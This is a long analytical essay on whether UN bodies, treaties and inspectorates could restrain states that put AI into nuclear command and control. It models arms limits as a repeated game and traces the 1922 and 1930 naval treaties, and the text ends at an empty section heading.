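# Whether international institutions can restrain states that build AI-controlled weapons of mass destruction

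## The weapons, the meaning of AI control, and the institutions

Since 1945 governments have tried to limit the most destructive weapons through the United Nations (UN), to which almost every state belongs, and through treaties that bind only the states that join them. Armed forces have now begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), which complicates this work. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses the term broadly, for computing techniques that solve complex problems that only human thought could solve before. Nine states have, or are believed to have, nuclear weapons. They are Russia, the United States, China, France, Britain, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear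 Weapons called on these states to keep their nuclear weapons under human control, at a conference that all nine boycotted.

Suppose one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) lets software take part in launching its nuclear weapons, and other governments find out and object. Who could make it stop, and by what power, would depend largely on what the software does and which body takes up the complaint. A program that sorts radar signals raises a different problem from one that can fire the weapons, and most of the bodies can only advise.

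### Weapons of mass destruction

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments had to settle which weapons fell outside its work. The commission listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons*, 1990). Radioactive material weapons, now called radiological weapons, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

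Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed a different test to the same commission. According to TIME's *Armaments*, he would have counted any invention able to destroy life and property on the scale of a plague, flood, famine or earthquake. Because this test depends only on effect, it would include a large enough fleet of ordinary bombers but not a vial of nerve agent. The commission's list goes mostly by type, so a chemical weapon belongs to the category however few people it kills. This matters in practice because governments have used chemical weapons for assassinations as well as on the battlefield, as *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a study of automated nuclear launch, points out. Only the last item on the list, which covers future weapons, is defined by effect, and it is the reason anyone can ask whether a large drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction.

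Classifying a weapon as a weapon of mass destruction does not by itself make it illegal. Separate treaties ban biological and chemical weapons for the states that join them, and the nuclear ban treaty binds none of the nine nuclear-armed states. Under the 1948 definition, the warheads in a missile force are weapons of mass destruction. An AI system that helps run the force is not, but it changes how the decision to use the warheads is made.

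### Degrees of AI control

A weapon is AI-controlled if an AI system takes part in the decision to use it. The system's role can range from sorting data to deciding on war, so the term is vague unless the writer specifies that role.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds that discussion of AI in these systems centres on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. At the lowest degree of AI control, software searches radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, and a person decides what the result means. The software can report an attack that is not happening, as a partly automated Soviet system did in 1983, or miss a real one. Faster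 analysis might give leaders more time to think, but it might equally lead them to trust a result they cannot check.

Software that recommends options goes further by proposing which targets to strike, with which forces, and how soon. A human still chooses, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports a concern that people lack the time and independence to assess these proposals when the volume of data is high. An officer who approves every recommendation because only ninety seconds remain still makes the formal decision but has little control over what is decided.

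In the next degree of AI control, a person has already given the order and software steers the weapon. How much control the person keeps depends on how much the order left open. If a commander chose the target, the software only carries out that choice. If the software picks the target after launch, the weapon is autonomous, meaning that it selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats still disagree about the wording of this definition. According to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that also identify possible targets themselves, partly to exclude ordinary guided missiles.

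With launch under preset conditions, people write the rule in peacetime, and the system launches when its sensors show that the conditions hold. The Soviet "Dead Hand" came close to this, but it passed launch authority to an official in a bunker instead of firing by itself. Software with still more control would decide whether a situation calls for nuclear use, with no rule that fixes the answer beforehand and no person able to stop it.

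Schwartz and Horowitz define an automated launch system as one that, once turned on, could launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention. This includes both systems that follow a preset rule and machines that decide alone. The difference matters because advisers can read and debate a written rule, whereas even experts struggle to explain how many AI models reach their conclusions. Schwartz and Horowitz also give a reason besides speed why a leader might want either kind of system. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but the prospect of destruction would not stop a computer unless someone had programmed it to. A leader who hands over the decision may therefore frighten an opponent more.

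In the chapters that follow, human control means that a person has enough time, information and authority to stop or change a use of force. Governments use looser language. A human "in the loop" usually means that the system waits for a person's approval, while a human "on the loop" means that it proceeds unless a person steps in. Su and colleagues found that states share no definition of these phrases or of human control.

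By mid-2025 just over half of the nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control over decisions on nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" in all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. It also plans to connect nuclear command with a wider command network in which AI analyses incoming information, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes. The promise is imprecise enough to allow this plan, because no state has fully spelled out which actions are critical.

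### What each institution can do

Of these bodies, only the Security Council can give orders to every UN member. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Chapter VII gives the Council its strongest powers, which it must use in order. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains that the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then call for provisional measures to keep the situation from getting worse, and it may impose sanctions, which can cut trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers sanctions inadequate, it may authorise force, including a blockade.

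The Security Council could legally declare an automated launch system a threat to the peace, order its owner to disconnect it, and punish a refusal. But the Council has no army of its own. The Charter's drafters expected member states to promise it forces under special agreements, and no state has ever concluded one, so any military action depends on governments willing to supply troops.

The larger obstacle is the veto. Under Article 27, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. By long practice an abstention does not block a decision, but a "no" from any of the five defeats a text even if the other fourteen members support it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member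 can therefore veto sanctions against itself or an ally.

The Charter's other remedies depend on the same Council vote. The General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, must turn to the Council if the loser ignores the judgment. None of the five can lose its veto against its will, because all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for planning arms limits with the help of a Military Staff Committee, which consists of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. The Council then submits the plans to member states as proposals.

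The veto cannot stop the Security Council from discussing a subject, because procedural questions need only the votes of any nine members. Bruun and colleagues count three formal Council meetings on AI and peace, in 2023, 2024 and September 2025. South Korea called the last one without seeking a decision.

In the General Assembly, each member state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter, including disarmament, and a recommendation on peace and security needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. But the Assembly must refer any question that requires action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks.

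In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that contain AI, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The resolution is a recommendation, so it created no duty for them or for any other state. The American vote is hard to read as plain opposition to human control, which the United States had promised three years earlier. It may reflect an unwillingness to let the Assembly set the terms. The vote gave the majority a public record of which states support the principle and which will not vote for it, and campaigners can use that record when they press for a treaty.

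A treaty creates duties for the states that join it. Many arms conferences adopt texts by consensus, so any participating state can block one, whereas only five states hold a veto in the UN Security Council. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons follow the consensus rule. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers led to a weakened agreement that left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

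Its defenders make a serious argument that a rule on weapons is most useful when the states that have the weapons agree to it. Governments that lose patience can move to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN altogether, as they did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This gets them a stronger text, but the states that matter most may not join. The nuclear ban treaty is the extreme case, since none of its 75 parties has nuclear weapons.

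Inspectorates supply information. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) traces the bargain behind the agency to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under this bargain, states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and in return accept checks, called safeguards, that they use it for nothing else. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure what is there and compare it with the accounts. If the figures do not match and the state cannot explain why, the agency can report the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

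None of this would cover the launch software of a permanent member of the Security Council. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises the five permanent members as nuclear powers and requires only the other parties to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The inspectors also have no mandate to examine computer code, since their task is to account for uranium and plutonium.

Other governments could still act on their own by cutting trade with the offending state, expelling its diplomats or offering it something in exchange for restraint. But they could not lawfully bomb the system merely because it exists, since the UN Charter prohibits the use of force except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack.

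### Three aims and four questions

Arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament are different aims, although one treaty may serve several. Arms control means agreeing to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons while staying armed. Non-proliferation means preventing more states from getting a weapon that some already have. Disarmament means getting rid of the weapon.

Some opponents of nuclear weapons distrust a rule that humans must decide on nuclear launch because it is arms control rather than disarmament. Officials from states without nuclear weapons told their counterparts in closed meetings that the rule might make a human decision to use the bomb look legitimate. Su and colleagues report that objections to the rule led the United States to drop it from the updated version of a 2023 declaration on military AI for which it was seeking support.

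Each case from the naval treaties of 1922 onwards can be judged by the same four questions. The first is whether the powerful states accepted the limit. Signatures from states that had no such weapons to give up count for little here. The second is whether others could detect a breach before the violator had a usable weapon. A battleship takes years to build in a yard that foreigners can watch, but a satellite cannot photograph a change to launch software. The third is whether anyone punished a breach, by censure, sanctions or force. Chesterman concludes from the nuclear record that good norms are necessary but not sufficient for effective regulation, so an agreed rule is not in itself evidence of restraint. The fourth is how long the limit lasted. Some limits expired on a date set in advance, and others ended because a party withdrew or cheated. A treaty that collapsed after fourteen years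 may still have prevented building during that time.

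## When states accept limits on arms and when they keep them

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, because most weapons that can repel an attack can also support one. The neighbours cannot see its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state ends up less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, recount an older argument that fear alone can start an arms race between two states with no real quarrel, if each suspects the other of wanting more than it has. Such races are expensive, and rivals that limited their arms together could keep the same balance of power for less money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output.

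States rarely accept limits on arms and keep them. One reason is that a limit has to suit the states that own the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington research institute CNAS, weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people find it, and treats military value as more important. States banned lasers that blind permanently, but they gave up little because they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, yet the great powers have joined only the ban on chemical weapons.

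Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. Some agreements have still bound the strongest states. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes their success to mixed motives, since they served disarmament, stability and national advantage together. The United States, for instance, favoured limits on the kinds of arms in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Even when both sides would gain from a limit, each may hold out for better terms. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, traces this idea to the strategist Thomas Schelling.

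### An arms limit as a repeated game

Suppose two states have agreed not to build a certain weapon. Each year, each state either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R, the reward for restraint. If both arm, each receives P, which is lower because both have spent money on weapons and neither has gained an advantage. A state that arms alone receives T, the temptation, and the state it deceives receives S. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

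If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the two states play only once, each does better by arming whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other arms. Both therefore arm and get 1, although both could have had 3 by keeping the limit.

Real rivals face each other year after year, so if one state cheats now, the other may stop limiting its own arms later. This repeated version of the game has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s, according to Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002). Let d, the discount factor, be the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A patient government has a d close to 1, while a leader who expects to lose power within months has a low one. Suppose each state keeps the limit until it discovers that the other has cheated,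 and then arms every year from then on.

Keeping the limit for ever is worth R + dR + d^2R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). If cheating goes unseen for k years, the cheater collects T in each of those years and P in every year afterwards, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, and this simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

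With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other state notices a violation after one year, d must be at least 0.5, so a government need only care at least half as much about next year as about this one. If it takes three years, d must be at least 0.79, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. Slow detection alone can therefore ruin a limit that both governments would like to keep.

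S does not appear in the condition because only the victim of cheating receives it. S still matters before anyone signs, since a state that could receive it for several years without knowing has good reason to demand inspections first.

The formula applies only if the cheater drops back to P when the other state finds out. But a secret programme could finish first and leave the cheater strong enough to dictate terms. If the cheater's yearly payoff after discovery is W, the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − W). If W is 2, a three-year delay requires a d of about 0.87. If W is 3, the right-hand side equals 1, and no d below 1 can satisfy the condition. The cheater would earn 5 a year until discovery and 3 a year afterwards, against 3 a year for honesty, so even a very patient state would gain by cheating.

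Daley (2026) likewise argues in *Proving the Negative* that a state that expects a lasting and decisive lead in AI has no incentive to join even a modest scheme in which rivals only warn each other of large training runs. This holds even if the state is wrong about its lead.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Letting inspectors in would shorten k, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors see more than they came to check. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no forbidden missiles also learn how its guards work and where a bomb would do most damage.

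In one model of arms control, one state may arm and another may monitor it. The monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build more arms of its own, than keep the agreement. If the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reveal too much, no agreement can work, even when both governments would prefer one to an arms race. In early 1963, Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

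Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing except compliance, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the other side's response. This seems to contradict the repeated game, but their states can also bargain over the dispute behind the arms race. The state that might win the race can demand concessions for staying out of it, which in effect raises R. With perfect monitoring, the other side is no worse off than it would have been without a deal. The result depends on the states having something they can divide, and a government that wants lasting dominance may not accept any share as a substitute.

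The evidence comes from Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers in the Cold War. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with his own safety. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how empty its military stores were, and American officials decided that they could not accept their own proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere". These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the cost of the races, not how many treaties failed or how many of those failures were due to the fear of inspectors.

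An international inspection agency could in principle end the trade-off by entering the sites and reporting only whether the state had complied. States would have to believe that the agency was impartial and that no rival had planted spies in it. The worry about spies is realistic, since the CIA reportedly used the UN's inspections in Iraq for its own purposes.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

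How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the weapon. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they asked how easily an observer can distinguish its military from its civilian form, judging by its appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert one form into the other. They also asked how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

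| Military and civilian forms | Range of uses | Main obstacle to a limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | Few obstacles | Long-range missiles from about 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | Needs intrusive inspection, which states can often tolerate | Production of nuclear material |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | Inspectors may learn too much, so states restrict access or rely on their own intelligence | Warships, aircraft |
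| Hard to distinguish | Wide | Inspection is both necessary and too revealing | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since the 1950s |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Among its five technologies, they found only one arms control agreement, the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. Five is a small number, and they graded the technologies themselves. They claim that technology makes some limits much harder to design than others, not that it decides everything.

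A technology can also move from one group to another. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but within a decade the missiles had moved into underground silos and anyone with a satellite could tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreements that followed. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the rockets themselves had changed. The two changes happened at about the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

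Their study leaves out anything that is only part of a weapon, improves its performance or supports it, such as microprocessors and communications. That would also exclude software that advises on a nuclear launch. They expect most of these technologies to be hard to distinguish and widely used, which would put them in the dead zone, and launch software would probably fall there too. They also argue that states gain little by limiting such technologies. That may be less true of launch software, because each side benefits if the other does not launch by mistake.

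Another difficulty is that states usually try to limit weapons that somebody already has. Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that a government that is ahead keeps its work secret so that nobody can copy it. Its rivals do the same, so it cannot tell how close they are until the technology is emerging or already in service. An early limit appeals only to a leading state that is unusually far-sighted and suspects its advantage will not last. Canfil tests this argument on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems, and data about early agreements since 1850.

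In *The Opacity Trap* (2026), he returned to the question of why states wait. A Perry World House paper from the same year cites that article on another motive, the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new. It describes the obstacles to early agreement as real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would still apply to systems that will be changing for years. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) worry more about speed because they look at companies, whose model releases can affect international security faster than governments can write rules.

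### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a state from breaking an agreement unless it expects to lose more from the reaction than it gains from the breach. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that Iklé distinguished two military responses to treaty violations. A restorative response rebuilds the forces that the injured state would have had without the treaty. This is a weak deterrent, because the cheater can expect to end up no worse off than before and may get away with it. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than if it had never signed.

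In the repeated game, restoration means going back to P. If punishment instead lowers the cheater's yearly payoff from 1 to 0, the required d falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when detection takes one year, and from 0.79 to 0.74 when it takes three. If the other side protests for a while and then carries on as before, the cheater keeps T and no d is high enough to deter cheating.

Punishment also burdens the state that imposes it. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured country pays for more weapons and accepts the risk of a fiercer arms race. He expected governments to find reasons to avoid this, and he had little faith in world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought international organisations might sustain the will to punish, but that a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

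By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many of which had bodies to deal with suspected breaches. Roberts regards this as real progress, with the Security Council as the last resort. But when a treaty has many members, a breach may threaten only the violator's neighbours, a problem that Iklé, who wrote mainly about the two superpowers, did not face. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

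A government that detects a breach may keep quiet about it. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), which draws on declassified documents, found that American leaders obscured breaches of the nuclear rules when they believed a country's progress was irreversible and publicity would encourage others to follow. Otherwise they shared what they knew and tried to organise punishment. The public record of violations is therefore incomplete, probably most of all for the cases where the rules had failed worst.

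### Whether institutions make a difference

Realists such as John Mearsheimer think that institutions reflect the balance of power and do little to change it. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), he argued that the strongest states create institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power. He wrote that states, with no authority above them, worry about relative gains as well as cheating. A state may reject a deal that benefits both sides if it gains less, because the other side can turn its larger share into military strength. Inspectors can reduce the fear of cheating, but they cannot correct an unequal bargain.

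Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accepted that states act from self-interest and that power shapes institutions, but argued that institutions still matter because they supply information and make agreements easier to reach and promises easier to believe. In the repeated game, this means a smaller k and a clearer definition of cheating. Information about who gains what can even ease the worry about relative gains. They also asked why governments would spend so much on institutions that had no effect. Dai, who works in the same tradition, complains that its members have made little effort to specify how institutions collect the information their argument depends on.

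A realist can easily answer Keohane and Martin's question by saying that governments fund institutions that serve them. Cases in which the great powers agree cannot show whether realism or institutionalism is right, because both predict success. The useful cases are those in which a powerful state would gain by breaking an arms limit but keeps it because other states would find out.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to keep. In the terms used above, these states would not value R more than P. This may be true of some disputes, but it is too strong as a general rule. CNAS points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, whose aims were also opposed, concluded several successful treaties.

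Scholars also disagree about what it means that states mostly keep their treaties. They generally agree that states do, and Simmons notes in a 1998 review of the research that even the realist Hans Morgenthau accepted this. But Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, consider the overall level of compliance impossible to verify and treat general compliance only as a working assumption. They think that when states fall short, the cause is usually unclear wording, a lack of means or the time it takes to change course, and less often deliberate cheating. On this view, help and discussion will usually achieve more than sanctions.

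Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties and have done so with little enforcement. They argue, however, that states choose which treaties to write and often write ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance then results from choosing easy promises and is no evidence of how states would behave under a demanding treaty. Downs and colleagues therefore call it dangerous to base policy on compliance rates.

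In the repeated game, lowering the temptation from 5 to 3.2 while leaving R at 3 and P at 1 represents a treaty against a weapon that hardly anyone wants. If detection takes one year, the required d falls from 0.5 to about 0.09. Almost any government would comply, and an observer might conclude that enforcement was unnecessary.

Downs and colleagues have the stronger case on arms treaties, because the temptation to violate them is seldom small. Dai reports their finding that the expectation of punishment helped keep some US-Soviet agreements in force, although the treaties had no formal provisions for punishment. Chayes and Chayes are more persuasive about the many smaller disputes over wording and procedure, which a threat of sanctions could easily make worse.

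A low rate of compliance can also mislead, because a treaty that states violate may still restrain them. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a large scale, but Trager thinks the ban probably still reduced the role of these weapons in world affairs. By 2022, Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to possess them, and scientists could not admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know with much certainty what states would have built without the treaty.

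## Limits on battleships, 1922 to 1936

Historians have an unusually good idea of what navies would have built in the 1920s without a treaty, because governments had already planned or ordered the ships. The United States was carrying out a huge building programme dating from 1916. Japan was building towards an "eight-eight" fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster ships with thinner armour. The last four ships in its plans would have displaced about 47,000 tons each and carried 18-inch guns. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), Japanese naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. Britain still had the strongest navy, but the First World War had left it short of money.

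The United States invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington, which opened on 12 November 1921. At the opening, Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, proposed that the United States give up 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Britain 23 and Japan 25, and that no country start building a new one for ten years. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle 1985) explains that Hughes wanted the navies to stop expanding, which would leave each with roughly its existing share of naval strength. He thought that if every government argued from its own needs, the demands would never stop growing. His own admirals, for example, had just told him that they needed twice Japan's strength.

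### The terms of the Washington treaty

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922. The treaty text, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every capital ship each navy could keep. As these ships wore out, their replacements could total no more than 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun of more than 16 inches. These tonnages were in "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew and ammunition but without fuel.

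The scrapping rules were specific and left little room for argument. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, each country had to make its surplus ships useless for war by removing the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio and aiming instruments, and either the engines or the side armour and conning tower. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ships or break them up, although it could keep one as a target.

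Most exceptions to the ten-year building holiday resulted from Japan's refusal to scrap the battleship *Mutsu*, which it had completed a few weeks before the conference. According to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018), a compromise let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, the United States finish two nearly complete ships, and Britain build two new ones. In return, all three scrapped more old ships.

Fanning calls the holiday a sham, because Britain and the United States converted some condemned ships into aircraft carriers. That seems too harsh. The treaty openly allowed each power two large conversions, which counted towards a separate limit on carriers.

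### Why the powers accepted it

Money mattered to all three of the largest naval powers. Markle reports that naval construction took up to a third of Japan's national budget. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted to cut spending to make room for welfare reforms. The United States could have afforded to outbuild both, but senior senators had warned the American delegation that Congress would not pay for the navy's plans. Senator William Borah had already led a campaign in Congress for a disarmament conference, and President Harding needed a success that would unite his party.

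The ratio was still hard for Japan to accept, because it fixed the Japanese fleet at 60 per cent of the American fleet and Japan's naval experts wanted 70 per cent. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to build no new bases or fortifications on certain Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. This partly compensated Japan, because an American fleet would have to fight in Japanese waters without a strong base nearby, and a smaller Japanese fleet could match it there. Japan's acceptance of fewer ships in return for a geographic advantage partly answers Mearsheimer's point about relative gains.

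Two further treaties dealt with the disputes behind the naval race. In one, four powers promised to consult each other. This replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance of 1902, which had worried the Americans. In the other, nine powers promised to respect China's territory. American naval officers complained that their country could no longer defend the Philippines, but Fanning argues that Congress would probably never have paid for that defence.

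Hughes also had an advantage in the negotiations because an American codebreaking office, later known as the Black Chamber, was secretly reading the Japanese delegation's cables. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegation to ask for a ratio of 10 to 7 and to fall back to 10 to 6.5 if necessary. The third choice was 10 to 6, provided that Japan kept the *Mutsu* and the powers reduced or froze their Pacific defences. The delegation was to avoid Hughes's original proposal if it could. The final agreement closely matched the third choice.

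The codebreakers helped Hughes, but they probably did not decide the negotiation. Each side had a reason to hold out for better terms, and the decoded cables showed Hughes how far Japan would go. *The Black Chamber* (2021), published by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, concludes that the cables helped his team bring Japan to its minimum position, but rates them as "of mixed importance" because some arrived late. Markle thinks they mostly confirmed what Hughes already believed. Hughes had settled on his plan before the conference and hardly changed it, and the American ambassador in Tokyo was also telling him that Japan wanted an agreement. Markle's account is more convincing, particularly since Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, had his own reason to settle. He warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, a new naval race would leave Japan with less than the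 60 per cent it was resisting.

### Checking the limits without inspectors

The treaty created no inspection body. Each government promised to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, laid the keel and finished the work, and to give the ship's displacement and main dimensions. *Disarmament in Perspective* (California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, found no sign that the negotiators of any of the naval treaties considered a formal control body. The navies apparently relied on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, and were mostly satisfied with what they learned. No international organisation policed the limits either. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, was not a party to the treaty, and the United States never joined the League.

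This worked for capital ships because they took a long time to build. Under the treaty's replacement rules, a navy could lay a new keel three years before the old ship was due to retire, which suggests that construction was expected to take about three years. A rival that noticed an illegal keel in the first or second year could begin building its own ship before the cheater had one to use. In the repeated game, the cheater would never collect the temptation payoff T, so even an impatient government would have little reason to cheat.

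The same method failed where foreigners could not go. Japan had agreed to build no bases on several Pacific island groups it governed, but it let in only a few civilians and no naval observers. American officers had at first scorned the idea of inspection, but by the 1930s they suspected Japan of fortifying the islands and wanted a better way to check.

### Competition moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty let navies build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as they liked. France had insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. Hughes settled for limits on each ship. Warships other than capital ships and carriers could displace no more than 10,000 tons, and new ones could carry guns of no more than eight inches.

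Cruisers had typically displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. After 1922 the navies competed to build "treaty cruisers", at or near 10,000 tons and with eight-inch guns. The treaty's maximum had in effect become the minimum, according to StMU Research Scholars, a student history site. France and Japan also built long-range submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. The treaty was only part of the cause. American officers had admired a large British cruiser during the war, and American planners had proposed 10,000-ton ships as early as 1920. But a cruiser was now the most powerful warship a government could add freely, and each navy had to assume its rivals would build to the maximum.

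President Coolidge called a second conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the number of cruisers and other smaller warships, which the 1922 Washington treaty had not done. France and Italy declined to take part, and Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. Britain wanted many light ones to protect its trade routes, while the United States, which had few bases in the Pacific, preferred larger ships that could sail farther without refuelling. The talks collapsed after six weeks. Much of the public blamed the admirals, and one critic suggested that people whose careers depended on navies could not be expected to limit them.

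The politicians kept firmer control at London in 1930. The London Naval Treaty, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and took nine more out of service. It also limited the three largest navies' total tonnage in every important class of warship.

| Class and year of limit | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US figure |
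|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers, 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines, 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

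Across the four classes of ship added in 1930, Japan received almost exactly 70 per cent of the American total, the share its experts had wanted for capital ships in 1921. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, which kept Japan above 60 per cent in that class for most of the treaty's term. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, so an "escalator clause" allowed Britain, Japan or the United States to exceed its limits if a country not bound by them built ships that threatened its security. The other two could then build in proportion.

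These concessions did not satisfy the treaty's opponents in Japan, where the navy had split into factions for and against limits. Fanning links the London compromise to the assassination of the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, and to the fall of the last liberal cabinet before 1945.

### Overweight ships and Japan's withdrawal

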